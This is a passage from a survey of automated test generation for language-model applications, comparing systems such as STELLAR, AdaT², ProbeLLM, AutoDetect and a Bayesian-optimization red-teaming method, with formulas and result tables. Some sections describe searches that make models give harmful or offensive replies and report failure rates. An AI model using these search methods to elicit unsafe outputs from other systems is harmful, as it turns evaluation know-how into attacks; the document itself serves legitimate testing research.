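Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, test the effect of giving a generator a fuller record of earlier results. Their system, built at Microsoft, tests an AI assistant that answers questions about meetings, looking for questions it answers badly, for instance by attributing a remark to the wrong person. One model, the planner, receives a condensed history of earlier questions and scores, including the good answers. It decides what kind of reasoning to test next, such as putting events in order or listing everyone who objected. A second model reads the transcript and writes ten questions that test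 it. A judge model scores each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness, and an answer fails if either score is 3 or below.

They ran several versions on five transcripts, three times each, with a limit of 200 questions per run:

| How the system chose what to ask | Share of questions that failed | Failures in 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with the history | 7.1% | 14 |
| All 200 questions written in one call, no feedback | 4.5% | 9 |
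| Random kinds of reasoning, no planner | 2.9% | 6 |

Khairy and colleagues emphasise that the full system finds 2.5 times as many failures as the random version. But removing the planner removes both the history and a model's judgement about which kinds of question are hard. The questions written in one call still benefit from that kind of judgement, and they found more failures than the random version without any feedback. The full system found about 1.6 times as many failures as they did. This comparison is also imperfect, because a model that writes 200 questions at once may repeat itself more than one that writes ten at a time.

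The timing of the failures is better evidence that the history helps. In the first round, with no history, the full system and the random version found about the same number of failures. By the fifteenth round, the full system had found 3.5 times as many. If the planner were simply better at guessing what is hard, it should have been ahead from the start, although the system limits its options in the first round.

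The planner doesn't need a new result before every question. Updating the history after each question instead of after every ten took more than four times as long and found failures at a similar rate, 6.5%.

### What current generators do with a failure

Copying is still a problem with newer models, as ProEval's repeated questions about counting apples showed. One response is to prohibit it in the prompt. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) describes a generator that writes new examples to improve an application and its training data. The generator receives a failed example, a description of the group of failures it belongs to, and a record of what happened. It is instructed to infer the underlying cause, build a new example around it, and then check that the new example isn't a copy or mere paraphrase, doesn't concern an unrelated cause, and has a correct expected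 answer.

These checks are verbal instructions that serve the same purpose as the minimum distance does for the combined score. They could also accept the sushi request, which the score might rank low even though it has the same cause of failure as the taco request. But if the diagnosis is wrong, the generator would reject the most useful candidates as unrelated.

Another way to prevent copying is to give the generator a summary instead of the failed tests. *EvoProbe* (2026) generates tasks for AI agents in rounds. After each round, it summarises the results for each category of task, describing what successful runs had in common and what failed runs had in common. It also records how far the agents got, including the last step each failed run completed and the stage it would have reached next. From the second round on, the generator receives this summary along with its original instructions.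 For the restaurant assistant, such a summary might report that it nearly always finds the right type of food but often loses the minimum rating when the driver changes the subject. *EvoProbe* therefore passes on information about both passes and failures, as the two rules require, though it doesn't tell the generator to keep away from the passes. (*ProbeLLM* summarises failures too, by grouping them into recurring types.)

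A model that sees earlier results but can choose what to ask next often changes subject after a failure. In *LivingArena* (2026), language models question one another and can react to each answer. The questioner's next question stayed in the same subject area 20.2% of the time after a wrong answer, compared with 4.0% after a correct one. Wrong answers made the questioner more likely to stay on a subject, but it still moved to another about four times out of five.

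Following up on earlier failures would often have revealed more. The researchers used the first two of four games between each pair of models to find subjects in which the answering model had failed, and the last two to test those subjects with new questions. When the same questioner returned to a known weak subject, the answering model failed 31.4% of the time, compared with 7.1% for control questions. With questions from a different model, the figures were 18.3% and 3.6%, so the weakness didn't depend on one questioner's style. A tester who wants a generator to pursue a failure should probably tell it to do so, and for how many questions.

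## How can a search procedure decide what to generate next?

A generator that receives earlier failures in its prompt has to find what they have in common and also write the next input. A tester can separate these tasks by having an ordinary program use earlier test results to choose a description of the next input, such as "Italian restaurant, rated at least 4, slangy". The generator then only has to turn that description into a sentence. The tester can also easily compare the program's choices with random ones.

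Two systems from 2026 work this way but use test results differently. STELLAR, from January, combines the descriptions of inputs that led to the worst replies. AdaT², from October, favours the kinds of change that have produced passing tests.

### A request as a list of numbers

*STELLAR* describes each navigation request by 13 features of three kinds. Content features record what the driver wants, such as the venue, cuisine, rating, price and parking. Style features include politeness, slang and whether the driver only hints at the venue. Perturbation features imitate small errors in speech and speech recognition, such as a missing word, a filler like "hm", or a word swapped for one that sounds the same.

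The program codes every value as a number. For values with a natural order, it divides the value's position in the list, counted from zero, by the length of the list. If the possible ratings are 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, the code for 4 is 1/4, or 0.25. Venues have no natural order, so their codes of 0 for a hospital, 1 for a bar and 2 for a restaurant are only labels.

Some combinations make no sense, so the program first applies rules that, for example, delete the cuisine when the venue is a car repair shop. The generator, GPT-4o mini, then writes a request based on the description and ten example requests. Two experts checked 50 of its requests and judged 93.5% of them valid on average.

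### Scoring the replies

STELLAR chooses descriptions by evolutionary search. Each description gets a fitness score, which is better when the application's reply to the resulting input is worse. New descriptions then inherit features from those with the best scores.

A search procedure needs a graded score, not just a pass or fail, to decide what to generate next. If the first 20 requests all pass, pass-or-fail results give the program no reason to prefer one over another. A graded score shows which came closest to failing, as AdaTest's scores did for the sentences about negation. When STELLAR tests whether models give harmful replies, the judge model therefore rates each reply from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) during the search. STELLAR uses yes-or-no verdicts only after the search ends, to count failures.

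For navigation requests, the search uses the same two scores that decide whether an input fails, one for content and one for wording. The content score gives the type of venue twice the weight of any other condition. Suppose a driver asks for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4, and the assistant recommends a Chinese restaurant rated 4. If the wrong cuisine earns nothing and the program divides by the total weight, the score is:

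(2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.75

This input just reaches the threshold, so it passes the content check. The search still prefers it to a request with a perfect reply, so its features are more likely to reappear in later tests.

The wording score is a weighted sum of three grades from the judge: 0.55 for relevance, 0.30 for directness and 0.15 for offering a next step. The researchers fitted the weights to ratings from ten people at BMW. If each grade runs from 0 to 1, a relevant reply that is somewhat wordy (0.5) and offers no next step (0) scores 0.70. That reply counts as a failure even if the restaurant is exactly right, and the search will look for more requests like the one that produced it.

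### One request through a crossover

The search starts with 20 random descriptions and tests them. It then repeats these steps until the time runs out:

1. Selection: draw small groups from the 20 at random, and take the input with the worst reply in each group as a parent.
2. Crossover: swap some of the features of two parents to make two children.
3. Mutation: occasionally change a feature of a child at random.
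4. Testing: have the generator write the children as sentences, run them and score the replies.
5. Survival: keep the 20 inputs with the worst replies.

*STELLAR* illustrates crossover with two parents that swap their cuisines. The first matches the request "Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4", and the other sentences below are invented:

| Input | Venue | Cuisine | Rating | Possible sentence |
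|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | restaurant | Italian | 4 | "Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4." |
| Parent 2 | bar | German | 5 | "Find a German bar with five stars." |
| Child 1 | restaurant | German | 4 | "I'd like a German restaurant rated at least 4." |
| Child 2 | bar | Italian | 5 | "Any five-star Italian bars nearby?" |

Venues and cuisines swap as whole values because a bar and a restaurant have no midpoint. Parents with ratings of 4 and 5, however, can also produce a child with a rating of 4.5. In the navigation experiments, each of the 13 features then had a 7% chance of mutating, or just under one change per child on average. Mutating two features could turn the Italian restaurant into a French bakery.

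Two scores don't always identify a single worst reply. One reply may score 0.4 for wording and 0.9 for content, while another scores 0.9 and 0.3. The search ranks both ahead of a reply that scores 0.9 on each. Among inputs of equal rank, it prefers those whose scores differ most from the others', which helps keep inputs that produce badly worded replies and inputs that produce factually wrong ones in the population.

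### How crossover stays close to failures

Crossing two failing inputs is a way of following the rule to stay close to known failures. The distance here is the number of features that differ, which is the measure that Chen and colleagues suggested for adaptive random testing. If a child takes every feature from one parent or the other, then before any mutation:

d(parent 1, child) + d(child, parent 2) = d(parent 1, parent 2)

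For example, if two failing requests differ in six features, their child differs from the nearer parent in at most three, but it can still be a combination that the search has never tried.

This kind of closeness differs from closeness in an embedding, which may group the failed taco request ("Nothing under four stars") with taco requests that pass. If the feature list includes whether the driver states the rating plainly or indirectly, crossover can keep the indirect rating and change the cuisine from Mexican to Japanese, giving something like the sushi request from earlier. The new request differs from the taco request in most of its words but in only one listed feature.

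However, the search can only preserve features that are on the list. STELLAR has a feature for hinting at the venue but none for how the rating is worded. If the indirect rating caused the taco failure, the description would omit it, and the generator might write children with plain ratings, which the assistant handles well. An embedding doesn't need a list, but it can't separate the relevant detail from the rest of the sentence.

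Crossover can also break up the combination that caused a failure. Suppose a request fails only when it contains both slang and a missing word, and the other parent has neither. If each feature is equally likely to swap or stay, the two end up in the same child half the time. If the failure needs three features, all three end up together only a quarter of the time. This matters less once most of the population shares the features needed for the failure, since swapping identical values changes nothing. But by then the tests have become more alike, which is why Sorokin and colleagues later built the more diverse STELLAR-D.

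STELLAR doesn't follow the other rule, which is to keep away from known passes. A passing request tends to drop out of the population because its scores are good, but the search can return to the same area without penalty.

### STELLAR against random combinations

The experiments in the original paper included a control that the AdaTest studies lacked, a random search that used the same features and generator but ignored the scores when choosing what to test next. Any advantage for STELLAR over random search should therefore come from its use of feedback.

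The researchers tested six models on harmful requests for two hours per run and two navigation assistants for three hours per run. One assistant was an open-source program with data on US businesses, and the other was an industrial system from BMW. Each run produced about 1,000 tests, and the results are averages over six runs. The comparison included random search, a method that tries to cover all combinations of four features, and, for harmful requests only, ASTRAL.

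*STELLAR* reports up to 4.3 times as many failures as the baselines, and 2.5 times as many on average. The counts exclude near-duplicates, empty requests and requests for places that aren't in the database. On harmful requests, the share of STELLAR's tests that failed ranged from 27% for GPT-5-Chat to 80% for Mistral 7B. ASTRAL did better than both random search and the four-feature method for only two of the six models, so covering combinations systematically helped much less than using earlier test results.

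Sorokin and colleagues later ran the original search again on newer models and more applications, with two hours per run:

| Application | STELLAR's failures as a multiple of random search's |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, six models | 1.9 to 7.5 |
| Open-source navigation, three models | 2.1 to 3.7 |
| BMW navigation, three models | 1.5 to 1.7 |

STELLAR again found more failures, but its advantage was smaller on BMW's system, which is closest to what a developer would test. On another BMW prototype, which controls windows, lights and heating, guided search found significantly more failures than unguided methods, but with only one of three models.

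Some of the guided search's advantage over random search may also come from the judge's mistakes, because only the guided search favors inputs near those the judge wrongly marked as failures. For the wording of navigation replies, the judge had an F1 score of 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement with human ratings.

### Keeping a tally for each kind of test

A simpler procedure records how often each kind of test has failed and uses that record to choose the next kind. Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini (2026), in *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026*, describe a contest between four tools that tested an assistant that answers questions about a car's manual. A test failed if the assistant left out a relevant safety warning, such as one about fitting a child seat. Each tool ran for two hours on each combination of two assistants, two manuals and two models, and the organisers repeated this six times.

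One entrant, Warnless, was more likely to choose warnings that the assistant had already omitted. On average, 43% of its tests failed, compared with 28% for a generator that chose warnings at random. But it exposed hardly any more of the manual's warnings, 42% compared with 41%. Another entrant, ATLAS, prioritized warnings it had not yet explored. Its tests failed about as often as Warnless's, and it exposed 54% of the warnings.

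The highest failure rate, 57%, came from Exida, whose published description mentions no use of earlier failures. It invents a realistic situation, gives the driver an aim and then writes a question, such as one about stopping to check a child seat on the way to the airport in freezing weather. The tools wrote their questions differently, so the contest can't isolate the effect of choosing warnings by their results. But it suggests that how a tool writes its questions can matter at least as much as how it chooses warnings.

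### AdaT²: statements and instructions

AdaT² also chooses between kinds of test, but it draws its descriptions from the application's replies. It tests whether conversational agents follow their policies, such as an airline's rule that all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. Like AgentEval, it starts by exploring the agent through conversation.

A language model then extracts statements from the agent's replies. Each statement gives one condition and the expected behaviour, and the program stores the reply as evidence. This works because agents often explain their rules, especially when they refuse a request. The method assumes that the agent usually follows its policy. If an agent consistently applied a wrong rule, AdaT² would extract that rule as the expected behaviour, and the resulting tests would pass.

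A plain test checks a single statement. For a transformed test, the generator receives a statement and one of 91 instructions, such as "omit one required input". Lin and colleagues describe a test built from a statement about refunds and an instruction to approve only part of a proposed change. The user proposes moving two business-class flights to economy, then approves the change for the first flight only. The agent should say that changing only one flight isn't possible. The test therefore checks the cabin-class rule, although the statement was about refunds.

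For a retail agent, 126 statements and 91 instructions form 11,466 pairs, but a run could try at most 400. Many pairs are useless, such as an instruction to set a number to zero paired with a change of cabin, which involves no number. The generator marks such pairs as not applicable, but each one still uses up an attempt.

AdaT² chooses the statement first, by its novelty:

novelty(h) = 1 − (highest cosine similarity between h and any statement already used in a transformed test)

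It takes the statement with the highest novelty. This is the rule of ordinary adaptive random testing, with statements in place of inputs.

### Bandits and upper confidence bounds

Choosing an instruction is a multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Always playing the machine that has paid best so far can miss a better one that began with a few losses, while playing all of them equally wastes money on the bad ones. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (Kaufmann, 2016) defines regret, the loss to minimise, as the expected difference between the winnings from always playing the best machine and the gambler's actual winnings.

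One solution is to judge each machine by an optimistic estimate of its payout, called an upper confidence bound. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a common formula:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of plays on all machines and n is the number on this one. A machine can score highly because it has paid well or because the gambler has hardly tried it. As n grows, the second term shrinks and the score depends mostly on the machine's average payout.

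AdaT² uses a variant called Bayes-UCB, which Kaufmann, Cappe and Garivier introduced in *On Bayesian Upper Confidence Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2012). This method keeps a probability distribution for each option's average reward and uses a high quantile of it as the score. At attempt i, AdaT² uses the value that the average reward has a probability of 1 − 1/(i + 1) of staying below. That probability is 95% at attempt 19 and 99% at attempt 99. If all average rewards from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start, the scores are:

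| Rewards so far | Estimated average | Score at attempt 19 | Score at attempt 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward of 1 | 0.67 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.950 | 0.990 |
| One reward of 0 | 0.33 | 0.776 | 0.900 |
| Five of 1 and five of 0 | 0.50 | 0.729 | 0.806 |

The option with a single 0 has the lowest estimated average, but it outranks the option with five rewards of each kind because one result is weak evidence. Its score also rises while the program tries other options, so a bad first result doesn't permanently exclude it.

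### How a pass or a fail changes the next choice

AdaT² keeps two distributions for each instruction. One is for the probability that the instruction applies to a statement, and the other is for the average reward of the tests it produces. With the rewards given earlier (1 for a pass, 0.5 for an inconclusive verdict and 0 for a fail), the program adds a test's reward r to the count of successes and 1 − r to the count of failures:

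| Outcome of the attempt | Change to applicability | Change to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pair not applicable | 1 failure | none |
| Test passes | 1 success | 1 success |
| Verdict inconclusive | 1 success | half a success, half a failure |
| Test fails | 1 success | 1 failure |

The instruction's score is the product of the two upper quantiles and a penalty for reuse:

score(k) = q(applicability) × q(reward) × γᵐ

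Here m is the number of earlier attempts with instruction k, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1, so the penalty encourages variety.

AdaT² therefore uses failures in almost the opposite way to Yoon and colleagues' proposal. In the bandit example, if the first test from an instruction exposed a real fault, that instruction's reward score at attempt 19 would be 0.776 instead of 0.950, below the score of an instruction the program has never tried. Lin and colleagues accept this drawback because they expect real faults to be rare.

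### More valid tests, but few failures

Lin and colleagues compared AdaT² with AgentEval on four agents, using the same exploratory conversations and generator. They call a test explicitly valid if everything it expects of the agent follows from the agent's prompt, code or knowledge base. A separate language model judged validity, and its labels matched a human expert's on 85% of a sample of 60 airline tests.

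| Agent | AgentEval: tests | AgentEval: explicitly valid | AgentEval: confirmed failures | AdaT²: tests | AdaT²: explicitly valid | AdaT²: confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 90 | 55.6% | 3 | 300 | 83.3% | 1 |
| Banking | 91 | 68.1% | 1 | 300 | 81.7% | 1 |
| Retail | 83 | 66.3% | 1 | 276 | 77.2% | 9 |
| Telecom | 86 | 47.7% | 1 | 300 | 62.7% | 1 |

AdaT² had the higher share of explicitly valid tests for every agent. AgentEval's tests more often checked for generally good behavior that the agent's rules don't require, such as asking for a missing detail. But AdaT² did not find more failures per test. It had 12 confirmed failures, or 1.0% of its tests, while AgentEval had 6, or 1.7%, though both counts are small.

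AdaT² did better at regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Lin and colleagues made eight faulty copies of the airline agent and eight of the retail agent, each with one passage of its policy rewritten. A test detected a fault if it passed on the original agent and failed on the copy because of the change. AdaT² detected all eight airline faults and four retail faults, compared with five and two for AgentEval. Rewarding tests that pass suits this purpose, since a test that already fails on the original can't detect a new fault.

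However, AdaT² had more than three times as many tests. AgentEval missed three airline faults mainly because few of its tests checked the affected rules. It had 0, 3 and 1 such tests for the three faults, while AdaT² had 7, 13 and 13. A random 90 of AdaT²'s 300 tests would include about 2, 4 and 4, so suite size explains much of the difference, though probably not all of it.

A simpler generator, which received the exploratory conversations without any statements or instructions, also did fairly well. Its tests detected six airline faults and one retail fault, though it wrote only 126 airline tests and 83 retail tests before it could produce no new ones. When Lin and colleagues compared equal numbers of tests, the simpler generator's tests covered at least as many of the agents' explicit rules as AdaT²'s plain tests did.

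### Adaptive choice against random choice

Lin and colleagues also replaced parts of AdaT²'s selection method and had each version write 50 transformed tests for the airline and retail agents. They repeated this three times. One version chose uniformly at random among the untried pairs under consideration. Another used a fixed ranking, keeping its initial estimates for the instructions instead of updating them from results.

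| Average per run | AdaT² | Random pairs | Fixed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed, airline | 52.0 | 74.7 | 54.7 |
| Attempts needed, retail | 52.8 | 70.5 | 51.8 |
| Rules covered beyond the plain tests, airline | 17.8 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| Rules covered beyond the plain tests, retail | 16.6 | 13.9 | 16.9 |
| Valid tests with a failing verdict, airline | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Valid tests with a failing verdict, retail | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

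AdaT² needed 25–30% fewer attempts than random choice and covered about three more rules per run. It didn't produce more failing tests, which is unsurprising given its reward. However, there was fewer than one failing test per run, so this comparison has little statistical power.

The fixed ranking needed about as few attempts as the full method, so most of the saving came from the initial estimates of which instructions usually apply. Learning from earlier test results did seem to raise the share of valid tests, by eight percentage points over the fixed ranking for the airline agent but by under three for the retail agent. With 91 instructions and only about 52 attempts, the program couldn't try every instruction even once, so it had little to learn from. Kaufmann proved that a version of Bayes-UCB keeps regret about as low as possible over a very long run, but the proof doesn't cover so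 few attempts or AdaT²'s modified score.

A bandit can also favour whatever exposes failures. Lin and colleagues cite COLEMAN, a system that orders conventional software tests in this way. *No Attack Required* (2026) uses a bandit to search for violations of agent skill specifications, concentrating on the types of input change that have been most productive. AdaT² could reward failing verdicts too, but it would then favour instructions that produce bad tests. Rewarding only human-confirmed failures would avoid this, but at about one confirmed failure per 100 tests, most instructions would never receive a reward.

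## Does directed generation find more failures than selection from an existing pool?

The main reason to generate new test inputs when a developer already has a thousand logged requests is that few of those requests may cause failures. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee et al., 2023) compared a method that selects inputs from a pool with one that also edits them. In the same number of tests, the editing method found about four to ten times as many failures when fewer than 5% of the pool's inputs caused failures, but only 1.1 to 1.6 times as many when more than 10% did. Several other comparisons between new and existing inputs leave out an adaptive selector, so they may overstate the benefit of generation.

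### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires the same application, oracle and budget for both methods, and a selector that uses earlier results, as the generator does. Clotho's selections failed more than twice as often as random ones, so a generator could find more failures than random selection but still fewer than Clotho. STELLAR's gain over random search doesn't show whether generation finds more failures than selection, because both methods in that comparison generated their inputs.

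The budget has to include the cost of writing the inputs, which can exceed the cost of running them. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, spent $28.24 having GPT-4o write 20,000 multiple-choice questions and $0.35 having GPT-4o mini answer them. For the price of one new question and its answer, they could have run about 80 questions from an existing pool. With DeepSeek-R1, which writes long reasoning before answering, the answers cost $48.36, more than the questions. Writing the inputs would be a small part of the cost for the restaurant assistant, because each test takes ten model calls.

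The tester also has to remove duplicates and invalid inputs before counting failures. Otherwise the comparison favours the generator, because a pool with carefully checked answers produces fewer false failures.

### How ProbeLLM searches

*ProbeLLM*, published at a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes a generator that divides its budget between exploring new subjects and following up on failures. The generator tests models directly, using questions with one checkable answer. It first asks questions from an existing benchmark until the model has got a few wrong. Each of those failures becomes a starting point in two search trees, called Macro and Micro. Each node in a tree is a question the model has answered, and the generator expands the tree by writing a new question from an old one.

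In the Macro tree, the generator writes questions on new subjects. The program clusters the questions asked so far by their embeddings, takes the one nearest the centre of each cluster, and prompts the generator to write about something different from all of these. In the Micro tree, the generator keeps the subject and changes a detail, such as a name or an attribute. For the restaurant assistant, a Micro step might turn "Any decent tacos round here? Nothing under four stars" into the same request for ramen, while a Macro step might produce a question about parking.

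The program decides which question to expand with an upper confidence bound, much like the one for slot machines. For a parent node u and its child v:

score(v) = E(v) / N(v) + β × √(log N(u) / N(v))

N counts how often the search has written a new question from a node or from its descendants, and E counts how many of those new questions the model failed. The constant β sets how strongly the search favours nodes it has rarely tried. (The program treats a count of zero as 1.)

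Suppose β is 1 and the parent's count is 20. One child has led to 6 failures in 8 attempts, and a second to 1 failure in 3. With natural logarithms, their scores are 1.36 and 1.33, so the program returns to the first child. If the model passes the next question, the first child's score drops to 1.25, the second's rises to 1.34, and the search switches to the second. The program uses the same kind of rule to choose between the Macro and Micro trees.

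Micro steps stay close to known failures, since the search usually starts them from questions that have led to failures. Macro steps move away from all earlier questions, whether they produced passes or failures, as ordinary ART does. ProbeLLM has no separate rule for avoiding passes, but it gives lower priority to a branch that keeps producing them.

The generator can search the web and run Python code while it writes a question and works out the answer. If its code crashes, it can try again up to three times. If those attempts also fail, the program discards the question without counting it against the limit on tests, although the failed attempts still cost money. With GPT-5.2 as the generator, a finished test cost about five to ten cents on average.

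Finally, the program clusters the failures. A language model describes each error, and the program computes an embedding from the question and the description, so that the clusters reflect both the subject and how the tested model failed. A language model then describes each cluster based on a few typical failures and a few from its edge. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly, which helps to show where the weakness stops.

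### More clusters, but not more failures

*ProbeLLM* gave the search 100 tests for each of five benchmarks, or 500 per model. It then compared the clusters of failures with those found among the same models' failures on existing benchmark questions:

| Model tested | Clusters, benchmarks | Average size | Clusters, ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
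| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |

ProbeLLM produced more clusters than the benchmarks for every model, but not always more clustered failures. Multiplying the number of clusters by their average size gives about 240 failures from each source for Llama, and 149 from ProbeLLM compared with 228 from the benchmarks for Claude.

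Part of the difference in clusters may come from how ProbeLLM writes questions. Its Micro steps produce small variations on questions that failed, and a clustering program may put each set of variations in its own cluster. *ProbeLLM* also clustered an equal mix of generated and benchmark failures, and few clusters contained both. The generator may have found new kinds of failure, but the embeddings may also have separated the two sets of questions by subject or style.

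The comparison also lacks an adaptive selector, which would look for questions unlike the failures already sampled. The benchmark failures in the comparison were probably a small sample of those available, since one of the five benchmarks, MMLU, has about 14,000 test questions and a model like Llama 3.1 8B gets thousands of them wrong. An adaptive selector might have found more clusters in the rest of the pool.

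Some of the tested models are also old, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B dating from 2024. In a separate experiment with four of the benchmarks, GPT-3.5 failed 75% of the generated questions and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, failed 29%. The number of clusters fell from 16 to 5. Newer models also fail fewer benchmark questions, so it isn't clear whether the failure rate drops more for generation or for selection as models improve.

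Five people audited a sample of ProbeLLM's questions. They judged 93.6% of the questions answerable, 96.4% unambiguous, and 93.6% of the expected answers correct. They also agreed with every verdict they checked from the judge model. If 6 of 100 expected answers are wrong and GPT-5.2 fails 29 of those questions, about a fifth of its failures could be due to wrong expected answers.

The failure rate also varied with the generator, which is another reason for caution. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of the questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 46% of those written by Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model. A weaker generator is likely to make more mistakes in its expected answers, which may account for some of the extra failures.

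### ProbeLLM and AutoDetect

ProbeLLM's highest failure rates come from a comparison with an earlier generator, *AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024). *AutoDetect* divides the work between three roles, each played by a language model. An examiner breaks a task such as coding into topics. A questioner writes five starting questions for each topic, then writes more based on those the tested model answered worst. An assessor reads the worst answers and suggests new topics for the examiner to add.

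Cheng and colleagues argue that benchmarks are poorly suited to finding one model's weaknesses because they are designed to rank many models and their questions don't depend on any one model's answers. This is a good objection to running a benchmark from start to finish. But an adaptive selector chooses each question based on the model's previous answers, and their comparison didn't include one.

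The AutoDetect paper compares its method with other generators, including Self-Instruct, which writes new examples without using the tested model's results. Llama 2 7B, an early open-weight model, failed 56.8% of AutoDetect's adaptively written questions about following instructions, compared with 20.4% of Self-Instruct's. The figures were 96.1% and 71.5% for mathematics, and 92.4% and 38.7% for coding. AutoDetect also explicitly requests challenging questions, so feedback from the tested model may not explain the whole gain. Human reviewers checked 150 questions and found that about one reference answer in eight was wrong.

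*ProbeLLM* later ran its own version of AutoDetect on Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-5.2 writing the questions for both systems. The figures show the share of questions that the model failed:

| Benchmark that supplied the first questions | AutoDetect | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | 45% | 75% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 46% | 90% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67% | 86% |
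| SuperGLUE (understanding language) | 38% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56% | 78% |

These are large gaps, but the two systems had different oracles and budgets. In AutoDetect, a judge graded answers from 1 to 5, and grades of 1 and 2 counted as failures. In ProbeLLM, the judge checked whether answers matched the expected ones. An answer graded 3 would therefore pass in AutoDetect but might fail in ProbeLLM. AutoDetect had 200 runs of at most three rounds each, and its first round used unaltered benchmark questions, which would lower its failure rate if they counted. ProbeLLM started from questions that the model had already failed. *ProbeLLM* gives the figures only for reference, because the methods have different aims.

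Both systems generate questions, so the comparison does not show how well selecting from an existing pool would have done. It also does not include a version of ProbeLLM that ignores test results, so the gain could come from the search, the tools or the starting points. But failure rates rose with search depth on four of the five benchmarks, which is some evidence that following up on earlier results helps.

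### Selecting inputs or editing them

Lee and colleagues come much closer to a fair comparison. They looked for messages that make a chatbot give offensive replies. After each batch of tests, their program fits a Gaussian process, the statistical model ProEval also uses, and chooses messages that are likely to fail and unlike the failures already found. One version can only select messages from a pool, while the other also replaces a few words in each message it selects. Both versions had the same pools, the same limit of 20,000 tests and the same classifier to decide which tests failed.

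The table shows the share of tests that failed for BlenderBot, an early chatbot. The last column estimates the highest share that any selector could reach, using the random failure rate to work out how many failures each pool contains:

highest share = (random failure rate × size of pool) / number of tests

| Pool | Size | Random | Selection | Editing | Highest share for any selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
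| Messages written by the model Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 10.3% | 39.1% | 40% |
| Messages written by the model OPT | 500,000 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 70.8% | 100% |
| ConvAI2 (casual chat) | 116,000 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 44.0% | 6.4% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8% | 7.0% | 41.3% | 8.8% |
| Conversations meant to provoke chatbots | 63,000 | 25.2% | 50.2% | 65.2% | 79% |

The ConvAI2 pool contains about 1,280 failures, and selection found about 860 of them, or two-thirds. Even a perfect selector would have used most of its 20,000 tests on messages that pass. Editing found 8,800 failures, about seven times as many as the whole pool contains. Those failures were about as varied as the ones from selection, as measured by shared word sequences.

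The OPT pool, by contrast, contains about 21,000 failures, so a perfect selector could have found a failure with every test. Selection did badly here because the selector predicted failures poorly. When Lee and colleagues also gave the selector a rating of how offensive each message was, its failure rate rose from 11.4% to 52.5%, which closed most of the gap to the 70.8% from editing.

Editing also had an advantage that has little to do with finding faults in the chatbot. The classifier scored the message and reply together, so a ruder message could raise the score even if the reply stayed the same. In a second comparison, Lee and colleagues excluded offensive messages and gave both versions the rating. From the remaining Bloom messages, 6.4% of tests failed with selection and 15.6% with editing. For ConvAI2, 3.4% failed with selection and 21.2% with editing. Editing's failure rates were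 much lower than in the first comparison, but still much higher than selection's.

The results were closer on two chatbots based on GPT-3.5, with a limit of 5,000 tests and the pool of provocative conversations. The first chatbot failed 76.3% of tests with selection and 82.8% with editing, and the second failed 40.4% with selection and 64.2% with editing. When selection used the offensiveness rating, the failure rate was 88.1% on the first chatbot, higher than for editing without the rating, and 52.5% on the second, which was lower.

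Editing a few words is a limited form of generation. Lee and colleagues also tried the few-shot method from Perez and colleagues' study, in which a language model writes new messages after reading examples weighted toward past failures. On BlenderBot, the generated messages failed more often than selected ones for three pools and less often for two. On the GPT-3.5 chatbots, the generated messages failed less often in both cases, at rates of 47.2% and 23.0%.

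That method also used many more tests in practice, because it needed a result for every message in the pool before it could choose examples. This took 63,000 to a million extra tests, enough for a selector to run the entire pool and find every failure in it. However, the generators were small models from 2022, and a current model would probably write better messages.

### Rewriting every question in a pool

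A generator can also rewrite each input in an existing pool. *ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen et al., 2025) does this to update public benchmarks, because models may have seen the original questions and answers in training. A model that has memorized an answer can pass a question it couldn't otherwise solve, so an old benchmark may produce fewer failures than it should.

ArenaBencher works through the benchmark one question at a time:

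1. A language model describes the skill that the question tests.
2. The generator writes five new versions that test the same skill.
3. A judge model discards versions with a wrong answer or a different purpose.
4. Three models, drawn from a group of six, answer the remaining versions.
5. The program keeps the three versions that the models handled worst and shows them to the generator as examples for the next round.

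After three rounds, the hardest remaining version replaces the original question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 74.1% to 26.4%. The accuracy of the best of the six models, an instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B, fell from 90.1% to 58.6%. All six are small open-weight models.

Some of this effect comes from the feedback. When one model answered the candidates instead of three, the same kind of rewriting lowered Llama's accuracy less, to 41.3%. But Liu and colleagues didn't test versions chosen without any feedback, so it isn't clear how far accuracy would fall from rewriting alone.

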